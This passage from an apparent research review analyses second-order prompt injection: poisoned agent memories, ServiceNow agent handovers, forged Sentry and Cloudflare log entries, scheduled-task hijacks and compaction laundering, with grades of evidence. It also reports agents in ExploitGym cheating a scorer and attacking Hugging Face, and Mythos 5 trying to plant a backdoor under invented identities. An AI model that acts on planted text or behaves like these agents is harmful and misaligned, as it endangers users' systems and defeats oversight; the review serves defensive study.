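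### Refusals, failed retrieval and fuller memories

Many attempts fail because the agent never stores the false memory. Zhang and colleagues tried five simple handwritten attacks for comparison, including a plain request to save the memory. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never stored it in these tests, but with Grok 4.1 Fast the plain request fully succeeded in 78.6% of its background checks. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 often refused openly to save a suspicious memory, whereas other models that resisted tended to ignore it without comment. The high storage rates in both studies therefore depend on the attacker putting work into the text.

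A stored memory may also never be retrieved. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which memories to retrieve, it returned the planted one for 90% to 98% of requests on a related subject, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. When a planted memory reached the agent during an unrelated request, it changed the agent's behaviour in at most 17% of cases.

With all stages combined, attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks with tools. For unrelated requests, the highest rates were 1.0% in conversations and 5.0% in tasks with tools. The study's more prominent finding, that planted memories caused the intended actions in 60% to 89% of evaluations, covers only related tasks in which the memory had already been retrieved.

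MINJA's results depend partly on a nearly empty memory. The shopping and question-answering agents started with no records and the medical agent with four. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the share of later queries that went wrong on one medical database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. This is probably because questions about different patients had nearly the same wording, so harmless records took some of the few places in the agent's input that false ones would otherwise have filled. On the other medical database the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed.

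The models used in the MINJA tests are now old, and 100 queries is very few for a service with many users. Later tests by Yang and colleagues included memories that already held about 500 harmless messages. Across all their tests, every memory system was vulnerable, though the effects varied widely. A fuller memory can weaken an attack, as it did on the first medical database, but it is not a dependable defence. Neither study tested a memory that had been in use for years.

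## Can logs, tickets and scheduled tasks carry instructions to a privileged agent?

Companies keep tickets, error reports and logs for their staff, and agents now read many of these records too. The records are an easy place to plant text for an agent because outsiders can often write part of them, and the agents that read them usually work for administrators or engineers.

### Who writes a log

A log is a program's running record of events. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses "telemetry" to mean logs, performance measurements and traces, which record one request's path through several programs. Software writes these records automatically, but it fills some fields with whatever a visitor sent.

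*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a study of agents that investigate break-ins at cloud services, lists some of these fields, including the names of stored files, the details of a request and the text a browser sends to identify itself. A service should record these fields accurately, but doing so passes an outsider's words to everyone who later reads the log. Decoys, fake resources meant to attract intruders, add to the problem because an intruder who writes something on a decoy can expect a defender to look at it.

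Ollmann's 2004 case of the visitor statistics relied on the same weakness.

### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle help-desk tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and work together on a task. In November 2025, AppOmni published a test in which Aaron Costello, its head of security research, used a ticket to exploit this feature.

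Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One summarised tickets about technical problems. The other could read, create and change records in many of the system's tables. He also created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

That user filed a ticket and used its description to tell any agent reading it to copy the contents of another person's ticket into this one, and to find a different agent if it could not do so itself. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the more capable agent made the copy. The user, who owned the ticket, could then read the restricted text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

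Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who starts the conversation. Here that was the administrator, who was allowed to read the first ticket and edit the second. Every access check therefore passed, because it was applied to the administrator and not to the user who had written the request. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send record contents out of the system.

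Three default settings made the handover possible:

- The language model has to support agent discovery, and both models on offer did.
- Agents can call on each other only within a team, and ServiceNow automatically put all agents in the same channel into one team.
- An agent has to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when an administrator published it.

A fourth condition was that the agents' tools ran without human approval. Administrators can require approval for individual tools, but another setting overrides that choice for any agent with at least one autonomous tool. ServiceNow leaves this override off by default, which is the safer setting.

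ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it rewrote its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. In The Hacker News, a security news site, Costello himself called it "expected behavior" under the default options rather than a bug in the AI. Each feature worked as designed, since agents are supposed to find helpers and to use the rights of the person they serve. But that defence is weaker when applied to the features' combined result. An administrator who asks an agent to sort a ticket has not asked for a confidential record to be copied into it, and AppOmni observes that many administrators don't know their agents share a team.

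AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, reports no attacker using this path. Its test shows that the path existed under common settings, but not how often the agents would follow instructions planted this way.

### Log entries that steer a summary

An assistant that only summarises logs can be harmful even though its output goes to a person. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) documents an early example in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google's cloud customers manage their systems and has a feature that explains log entries.

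Tenable researcher Liv Matan put text into a web request's User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, and the customer's system logged it. When the customer asked Gemini about the logs, the planted text influenced the answer, which could then include a convincing link to a phishing page. An ordinary question about recent activity could lead Gemini to the hostile entry, even if the customer hadn't selected it. The customer had to open an extra panel to see the full entry.

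Tenable warned that an attacker might also misuse other services connected to Gemini, but the steps it published end with the misleading summary. Google learned of the flaw in December 2024 and by March 2025 had stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That fix closes the phishing route but does not stop a log entry from influencing the summary that an administrator reads, or that a second agent might receive as input.

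### Agents that repair the systems they monitor

Some companies go further and let agents diagnose and repair faults. An alert starts the agent, which searches the telemetry for a cause and proposes a remedy. Pasquini and colleagues explain that the proposal may go to an engineer or straight to another agent that can run commands on the affected machine. In the second case, a second-order injection can pass from a stranger's text in the log to the diagnosis, and then to the repair.

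The researchers built a tool, AIOpsDoom, that tests systems for this weakness. It makes requests that fail, so that the target's error log records text chosen by the attacker. Further failed requests can raise an alert that starts the agent and leads it to read that text. The attacker needs no account or inside knowledge for either step.

The planted text offers a plausible but false explanation of the fault and a matching remedy, such as reverting to an older database version with a known security hole, without ordering the agent to do anything. An agent looking for the quickest solution may adopt the remedy as its own conclusion, and an engineer who reviews the proposal may also find it reasonable. Pasquini and colleagues report that such text got past two widely available prompt-injection filters, from Microsoft and Meta. Checking the format of log entries doesn't help either, because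 the entries are well formed.

The models they name, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old, and the researchers assumed that defenders did not know about the attack. Few others have tested the question directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, treats AIOpsDoom as the direct test and notes that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

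The same team built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes user-supplied content from telemetry before the agent sees it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. This works because a diagnosis rarely depends on the exact words a visitor typed. Removing user-supplied content from a help-desk ticket would make it useless, because the ticket exists to convey the visitor's words.

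### Agentjacking

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security named an attack on coding agents "agentjacking". According to its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the injected text was in error events in Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from websites and apps.

A website has to send error reports to Sentry from its visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting them is public in the site's code. Anyone who copies the key can submit a false report. Tenet wrote reports that looked like real errors and included a section resembling Sentry's advice on fixing them. A developer then asked a coding agent to deal with the open errors. The agent fetched one of the false reports through Sentry's tool server, treated the advice as genuine and ran the attacker's program with the developer's privileges.

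Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys and saw more than 100 agents act on its reports. It calls this controlled testing, but some of the agents belonged to outside organisations, from individual developers to a Fortune 500 company. The evidence therefore goes further than the Google ADK case, where the step from one agent to the other worked only in a replica. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says that agents ran the program even when they were instructed to ignore untrusted data.

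The figure of 2,388 is the number of organisations to which a stranger could send a false report. An attack also requires the organisation to have a developer whose agent reads Sentry and can run programs, and the figure does not show how many do.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" on its side, and added a filter for one particular piece of text. *Emerging threats* (2026), by Nutrient, a software company that received similar reports, gives a technical basis for Sentry's position. It explains that a secret signature would not help, because any secret that a website gives to its visitors' browsers is also available to an attacker. Sentry could still mark more clearly which parts of a report came from outside, as Nutrient recommends for all such tools.

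### One company's forged alerts

Nutrient fared better than Tenet's success rate would suggest. On 3 June 2026, its error monitoring began to show alerts that recommended a diagnostic program and carried labels that looked like permissions for an AI agent to run it. An engineer asked his coding agent to investigate, and the agent refused to run the program because its name closely imitated that of a genuine one. Nutrient's security team then analysed the program and found that it would have sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, elsewhere. It had also been written to detect several well-known coding agents.

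It is unclear who sent the alerts. The program labelled its traffic as a responsible security scan by Tenet, and Nutrient thought the label was a disguise. But the alerts may have been part of Tenet's research. The website HEAL Security describes Tenet's own tests as using that kind of label, and the alerts began on the day Tenet contacted Sentry, six days before Tenet published its findings. However, HEAL Security also describes the data Tenet collected as limited in scope, while Nutrient found that the program sent every environment variable. Without confirmation from Tenet, the episode is weak evidence that criminals were already using the method.

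### When one agent vouches for the text

Basic Agentjacking is ordinary indirect injection, because the coding agent itself reads the false report. In August 2026, Tenet presented an extension called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference, and one part of it is second-order.

Sentry has its own agent, Seer, which analyses errors. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes what happened when the coding tool Cursor asked Sentry about an error. Seer read the false report and returned an analysis that presented the attacker's remedy as Seer's own finding. Cursor accepted the finding and ran the malicious program.

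This is the laundering step from the green-heading example, carried out with commercial products. A coding agent that would reject a raw error report might still accept an analysis from Seer, Sentry's own agent. The coverage of the talk gives no success rate for this step, so it is unclear how much Seer's involvement helped the attacker.

The other demonstrations used logs that a single agent read. Cloudflare, which protects websites from hostile traffic, blocked a malicious request and recorded it word for word. An analyst then asked an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistook the planted text for a security finding and tried to fix the supposed problem by redirecting the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that this worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code. In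 a third demonstration, the researchers used a public key for the monitoring service Datadog to plant a false alert, and Claude Code ran their program.

Coker (2026) reports in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This estimate seems to be based on 42% of them using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog. But a company that uses either product is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can act on them. SC Media reports a more informative figure from Tenet, which found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be open to the attack, six of them in the Fortune 500.

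### Tasks that run with no one present

A scheduled task is an instruction that the harness saves and carries out later. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two kinds in OpenClaw. A heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist stored in a file. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, the user sees no message. A cron job runs at a set time and can run in a separate session, with its results sent to a channel the user chooses.

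Unlike a request someone has just typed, a scheduled task runs with no user present to read the answer or refuse a dangerous step. The user gave permission when they set up the task, perhaps weeks earlier, and the material the agent reads may have changed since. Nobody can answer an approval prompt, so the harness must either stop the task or let it proceed.

Planted text can exploit this by sitting in material that a legitimate task reads or by getting into the task itself. In the green-heading project, a visitor's sentence in one day's summary changes the page once. If the sentence ended up in the maintenance agent's saved task, the heading would turn green again every night, even after a maintainer had changed it back.

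#### An address in a recurring task

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a case of the second kind in OpenClaw, which lets only the owner create scheduled tasks. An outsider emails a tip about a daily health check for the computer and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the tip in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a task that sends the results to the outsider's web address. OpenClaw accepts the task because the owner asked for it. The scheduler then runs it every day without further input from the email or the owner.

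The two researchers tested the crucial step on one reasoning model, which they do not name. They gave it the saved note, marked as outside content and accompanied by OpenClaw's standard security warning, and then the owner's request. The model produced a valid task with the outsider's address in 19 of 20 trials. In a two-stage version, it did so in 7 of 10.

These were small probes of one step rather than attacks on a running system, and Maloyan and Namiot postponed a full evaluation. The high rate is unsurprising because the owner had asked for what the email described, so a model that left out the address would have departed from the request. The owner could have caught the problem by checking the address, but the agent's action showed only that it was creating a task, not that a stranger had supplied part of it.

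#### Background checks and what users see

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied legitimate tasks that read outside material. OpenClaw runs its heartbeat in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background stays in the model's input when the user returns. In the experiments, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 visited a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where planted posts contained false claims about software, investments or academic papers. The user then asked the agent, with varying insistence, to save what it had learned, and started a new session. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent stored the false claim and the percentage in which the claim later misled it.

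| Request to save | Stored | Misled later, no web search | Misled later, web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Casual hint | 26.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Polite request | 40.0 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Direct instruction | 64.4 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Request to review the whole session | 91.1 | 75.6 | 42.2 |

The agents stored nothing until the user asked them to save, so an ordinary request completed the attack. The user had no reason to suspect that "today's session" included a stranger's post. The posts contained misinformation rather than instructions, and XSPI-Bench showed that models accept false facts more readily than planted actions. The results therefore show how background reading gets into memory, but not how often planted commands would succeed. They also come from a version of OpenClaw released in January 2026, and its developers have since considered removing uneventful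 heartbeats from the session.

In the MemGhost tests, where the emails did contain instructions, attacks on all six models fully succeeded more often when a timer started the inbox check. This was partly because an attack counted as a full success only if the user saw no sign of it.

#### Output that returns as a system message

A scheduled run can also pass text to another session. The GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled some cron jobs that an outside program could start. Each job ran in an isolated session, but OpenClaw could place the job's output in the main session as a trusted system message. An agent there would have seen outside text labelled as a trusted message from the harness. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity because the label could strengthen an injection but did not bypass any limits on the agent's tools.

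Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a scheduled task that keeps reinforcing a planted change to the file that defines the agent's character. If the owner corrects the file without checking the schedule, the task might restore the change.

The public evidence on scheduled tasks is limited to tests, one advisory and a demonstration, nearly all on OpenClaw or closely related systems. These sources contain no reports of an attacker using a scheduled task against a real user.

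## What has happened outside research tests?

Researchers carried out nearly all the known second-order attacks. The evidence falls into four grades. In a laboratory test, researchers build both the attack and the system they attack, as in XSPI-Bench. To show a flaw in a real product, researchers attack software that people use, as with ServiceNow's agents. In an attempt in the wild, an attacker with a motive of their own targets people who never agreed to take part. Confirmed harm means that such an attempt worked and somebody lost something, such as data, money or control of an account.

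Matsuoka uses a similar scale, except that his grade for real incidents covers both malicious files found in circulation and actual compromises. He also warns against adding grades together, because separate evidence for every step of an attack shows that the whole attack is feasible, but not that it has happened. In the Google ADK case, for example, the decisive step worked only in a replica.

### Recommendations planted through a button

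The best field data on planted memories come from marketing. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request to summarize the page already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found companies adding a second request that asks the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools produce such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

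If the assistant saves the request, the saved memory becomes the artifact in a second-order prompt injection across sessions. Because the visitor clicks the button, the assistant receives the text as the visitor's own request and may be more willing to store it. Microsoft adds that many of these sites publish comments from strangers. An assistant that has learned to trust the site might give those comments extra weight too.

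The figures count prompts and companies, so they don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or how many answers changed. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Experiments don't give a consistent answer either, since planted preferences seldom worked in XSPI-Bench but often did in the shopping-page test. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after a biased recommendation is hypothetical.

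Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend but gives figures for only one period. It also counted links in email, but the buttons are on web pages, so the true number of companies could be much higher than 31.

### Attacks on code repositories

In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw attacked public repositories belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, it ran its own commands at five of seven targets. Aqua Security's Trivy project was hit worst, with the attacker deleting 178 releases. Much of the campaign relied on ordinary flaws in workflows. For example, InfoQ (2026) reports that two of the attacks exploited scripts that inserted outside text into commands.

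In one attempt, the bot targeted a model by altering a CLAUDE.md file to steer Claude Code, which detected the manipulation immediately. The daily.dev summary calls this the first documented AI-on-AI attack. Although one agent wrote text for another to read, this was ordinary indirect injection, because the bot was the attacker's own tool and was not passing on someone else's text.

Another case from February 2026, also plain indirect injection, caused actual harm. On 9 February, Khan (2026), a security researcher, disclosed that a stranger could compromise releases of the coding agent Cline by steering the agent that sorted its issues. An anonymous incident tracker, ai-era's *Clinejection*, reports that an attacker did so on 17 February. The sorting agent obeyed text in an issue's title, the attacker obtained the project's publishing credentials, and a tampered version of Cline was available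 for about eight hours. The tracker is a weak source for these details, but its account fits the weakness Khan described.

A campaign in September looked similar but did not depend on a model. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, retells The Register's report on findings by the security company Radware. Somebody posted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each contained a hidden command that would run only if a workflow inserted the post's text directly into its own commands. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases but could not say whether any code changed.

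The attacker did not need to persuade anything, because the attack depended only on whether a workflow had the flaw. A maintainer can fix that flaw in the same way as SQL injection, but cannot fix an agent that reads the issue this way. Counting the 61 repositories as victims of prompt injection would be wrong, because the posts targeted scripts and most of the posts apparently had no effect.

Conventional attacks on repositories can also be far larger than Clinejection, which began with a single project. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes a malicious workflow that spread through stolen access tokens and collected credentials. The headline refers to tens of thousands of repositories, but the workflow ran in more than 1,800 of them.

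### The known cases by grade

The table covers only prompt injection, so it leaves out Radware's campaign. It includes some plain indirect injections for comparison with second-order ones.

| Grade | Case | Did the text come through another agent or an earlier session? |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory test** | Memory experiments such as XSPI-Bench and MINJA | Yes |
| **Flaw shown in a real product** | ServiceNow's agents | Yes |
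| | Google ADK | Yes, but only in a replica |
| | Seer's analysis of a false error report | Yes |
| | GitLost and Agentjacking | No |
| **Attempt in the wild** | "Summarize with AI" buttons | Yes, if the assistant saved the request |
| | Malicious skills | No, unless the skill altered the agent's memory |
| | Hackerbot-claw's change to CLAUDE.md | No |
| **Confirmed harm** | Clinejection | No |

Second-order cases are rarer where the evidence is stronger. One reason may be that attackers don't need a second agent. Cline's triage agent, for example, read issues written by strangers and could reach publishing credentials, so planting text for another agent would only have given the attack one more way to fail. If developers take such credentials away from agents that read untrusted text, attackers will have more reason to go through another agent.

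### A catalogue of attacks and a review of delayed ones

The catalogue by Brodt and colleagues contains 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Persistence was involved in none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 from 2025 onwards. The paper gives the 2024 count as five in one place and six in another, but its list of cases supports five.

Their definition of persistence is broad. Nine of the 17 persistent cases were retrieval-dependent, a category that doesn't require an agent to have written anything, and six were retrieval-independent. Of the other two, one used a code repository and one lasted only one session. Six of the 36 cases combined persistence with spread to another agent, application or user, and these come closest to second-order injection.

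Most entries in the catalogue are demonstrations, so the rise from three cases to 21 partly reflects how much researchers published. Brodt and colleagues date the first real-world financial loss to November 2024, when an AI agent lost about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The attacker typed to the agent directly and didn't need persistence. Persistence has become common in published attacks, but the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common it is in crime.

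Matsuoka found no public record of a delayed attack running its full course across many agents in the evidence he reviewed, which ran to 5 August 2026. In his scenario, a dormant rule reaches many agents, perhaps through a shared skill or memory. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates the rule, and the agents delete files and backups. Parts of this sequence had occurred separately.

Laboratory work has come closer. In AgentWorm, an experiment Matsuoka discusses, a single message led an agent on an isolated installation of OpenClaw to save planted text in its start-up file and pass it on to other agents. The whole attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. Once the text was in the start-up file, it survived five restarts in all 90 persistence tests.

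Matsuoka's negative finding applies only to his scenario, which requires large-scale destruction and a failure to contain or recover from it. A planted note that redirected one company's invoices would not count. He also chose sources that illustrate the steps of such an attack and does not present his review as exhaustive.

### Agents that shared a message board

Text can also pass between agents without an outsider planting it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some agents' tasks were accidentally impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

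The independent evaluator METR later examined the records with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The attack reached Hugging Face's live systems. According to Matsuoka, the only customer content it accessed was five datasets and some search metadata.

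On the board, artifacts quickly organised agents that had no other contact. One agent started the board by asking for help with an impossible task, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent with the same task received the first agent's notes and became a chief organiser. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to that organiser, sometimes through other agents.

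The messages contained mistakes as well as instructions. The founder told its successor that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but the agents spent much of the next two days trying to defeat it, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

This was not prompt injection in the strict sense, because OpenAI's own agents wrote the messages and the agents reading them were not mistaking an outsider's text for their user's wishes. The agents shared a goal, and METR describes agents that joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned task. A filter that looked only for text from outside the company would have passed every message.

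### The Mythos 5 test

A second case came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

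In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to put a backdoor, hidden code that would give it access to other computers, into a real open-source project. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent wrongly expected a machine in the simulated network to install the altered software, and it used invented identities to seek the maintainer's approval. A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

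Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, which The Hacker News calls "a count, not a rate". The actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of its 35 runs with Sol. These shares are also a poor comparison of the models, because some runs had a faulty task description and AISI has not shown that the conditions matched.

The clearest evidence about artifacts comes from another part of the episode. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Each agent had its own isolated machine, but the messages stayed on a public website where later agents could read them.

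The attempted backdoor was not the result of prompt injection, since nobody had planted text to make Mythos 5 behave this way. AISI says the agent was pursuing the task AISI had set. However, the agent also acted as an outside attacker by trying to inject instructions into other AI systems. SC Media reports that it opened an issue containing a hidden prompt for a developer's Claude Code agent, and that the person who had exposed the malicious code discovered this too.

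### What the counts miss

Victims often don't know that anything has happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Matsuoka notes that two of the organisations had not noticed the activity until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of relevant ones. In August, a search of those revealed a fourth incident, from January. These incidents were not prompt injections, but they show that even a developer with detailed records can overlook an intrusion. A person whose assistant saved a company's recommendation weeks ago has much less evidence to check.

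Records can also be incomplete or false. METR's data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified the record on a small scale. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore estimates.

Some prompt injection flaws never receive a CVE number, the identifier used in the public register of software vulnerabilities, so a count of CVE numbers would miss them. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed prompt injection attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to securityv0 (2026), none of the three flaws received a CVE number.

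Estimates of how common malicious skills are also vary widely. Snyk confirmed that 1.9% of the skills it scanned were malicious. A larger study that Matsuoka cites confirmed 157 of 98,380, or 0.16%, with one actor responsible for more than half. The studies differed in what they sampled and how they confirmed that a skill was malicious, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for agent skills in general.

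Security companies publish much of the evidence, and they have products to sell. In its article on the buttons, Microsoft recommends its own Defender software for finding such links. Datadog, one of hackerbot-claw's targets, writes that the campaign "validated the defensive controls" it already had. Vendors of detection tools gain from a large threat, and companies that are attacked gain from showing that their defences held. These interests affect which cases become public and how companies describe them, though they don't make the observations false.

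Independent investigators also face pressures. METR took no payment from OpenAI but relied on it for access, accepted free use of its models and let it remove confidential information. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Numbers can also change as others repeat them. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to over 50 companies, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

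## What happens to the record of origin when an agent summarises?

The simplest defence against second-order prompt injection is to let a privileged agent read only from trusted sources. The maintenance agent in the green-heading project already followed this rule, reading the triage agent's summary instead of the tickets. But the rule checks only who delivered the text, like the account check in the Google ADK case.

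*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that such a rule can fail completely. In its test, an attacker planted a false claim that a project had switched databases. A memory system that accepted every source always adopted the claim. A system that ranked sources by trust always rejected the claim when it came from the web, but always adopted it when a trusted tool passed it on. The adoption rate fell back to 0% only when the claim kept the low rank of its original source.

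*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) counts an agent's own summaries among the channels that launder text by hiding its untrusted origin, along with trusted tools that repeat untrusted material. A developer can remove such a tool but not the summaries, because an agent that runs for long enough has to summarise.

In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that the content may survive laundering intact. A later agent can still read that the heading should be green, but can't tell from the wording whether that was a visitor's wish, another model's guess or a maintainer's decision.

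### How compaction works

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and a long-running agent eventually produces more than that. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep working. When the conversation reaches a set limit, which developers may put far below the model's maximum, the harness sends the older messages to a model and asks for a summary, often under headings such as the user's goal, constraints, progress and next steps. The harness then replaces those messages in the model's input with the summary, which leaves the agent with no other record of that part of the conversation.

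Some harnesses also save the summary to long-term memory, so it can affect later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, note that compaction instructions usually don't ask the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. In their tests with the model GPT-OSS-120B, text written to seem important to the summariser entered memory in 45.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes, another agent system. It later influenced the agent in 11.3% of the stored cases on OpenClaw and 69.9% on Hermes, or about 5% and 60% of all attempts. Hermes loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw must search its memory.

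### Separate fields and flattened text

Inside a harness, each message is a record with one field for the text and another for its role, which shows whether the text came from the user, the model or a tool. Some harnesses send these records to the summarising model as they are. Others first combine the messages into a single block of plain text, with the role as a short label in front of each message.

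Flattening causes trouble when a file or web page already contains something that looks like one of these labels. A page can't change its own role field, but in flattened text the model has no way to distinguish a label written by the harness from an identical one written by a stranger. This flaw is unusually close to SQL injection, because ordinary code could prevent it by altering anything in a tool's output that resembles a label before joining the messages.

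In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) compared the two designs in nine open-source coding agents. He ran each agent's summarising instructions on models from three companies, passing the conversation in the form that agent uses. One tool result contained text that imitated a message from the user, approving a set-up step in advance. Another model then judged whether the summary attributed this approval to the user.

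| How the harness passes on the conversation | Harness | Summaries that recorded the approval as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattened into plain text** | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each (100%) |
| | OpenHands | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| | Cline | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| **Role kept in a separate field** | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each (0%) |

The contrast is strong evidence that the design matters, because the models and the planted approval were the same throughout. Sixty trials without a failure would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The planted words often survived in the role-keeping harnesses too, but the model recorded them as text from a document. In a related test with pi, Dabirsiaghi removed the imitation label but kept the words, and the rate fell from 87% to 6%.

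With pi, the false record appeared in the summary at every conversation length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens, which is close to the model's limit, although there were only three trials at each length. Repeating the compaction five times neither strengthened nor removed it.

### From a false approval to an action

A false approval in a summary does harm only if the agent acts on it, and agents did so much less often. Dabirsiaghi gave the summaries to a simple agent that could run commands without asking. With short conversations through pi, the agent ran the planted set-up program in all five trials. With conversations of about 112,000 and 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five. With long sessions through opencode, Cline and Aider, it ran the program in one of five trials each. With OpenHands it did so in four of five, but OpenHands shortens each event so heavily that the summariser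 received far less text. Dabirsiaghi therefore estimates a typical rate of about 20–40% for a full context window.

When the user really had approved the program, the agent also ran it in only two of five long conversations, so the decline with length was not because the agent detected the forgery. In a fuller summary, the approval was one line among many, and the agent tended to investigate first.

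False restrictions can work as well as false approvals. When planted text presented a folder as off limits, the agent's plan avoided that folder in 92% of cases, compared with 98% when the user had actually set the restriction and 6% when there was no restriction. A false restriction could lead an agent reviewing code to skip a file with a backdoor, although the test examined only plans.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack in the live pi product, with a scripted user and a set-up guide on a web page he controlled. In each successful run, the agent read the guide and at first refused to run the program. After compaction, the user asked a neutral question about what came next, and the agent ran the program. This happened in three of six runs with the planted text and in none of five without it. In the run he describes most fully, the summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that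 the user had approved the program.

The sample is very small: only three of the eleven runs succeeded, and chance alone would put all three among the six attacked runs about one time in eight. A sixth clean run is missing from the comparison because its agent ran the program before any compaction. The results also depended on the user's next message. A bare acknowledgement led to no executions, while a slightly urgent request led to some both with and without the planted text. The reported comparison uses the wording that separated the two groups most clearly. It shows that the attack can work in a real product, but the 50% is a rough figure even for pi.

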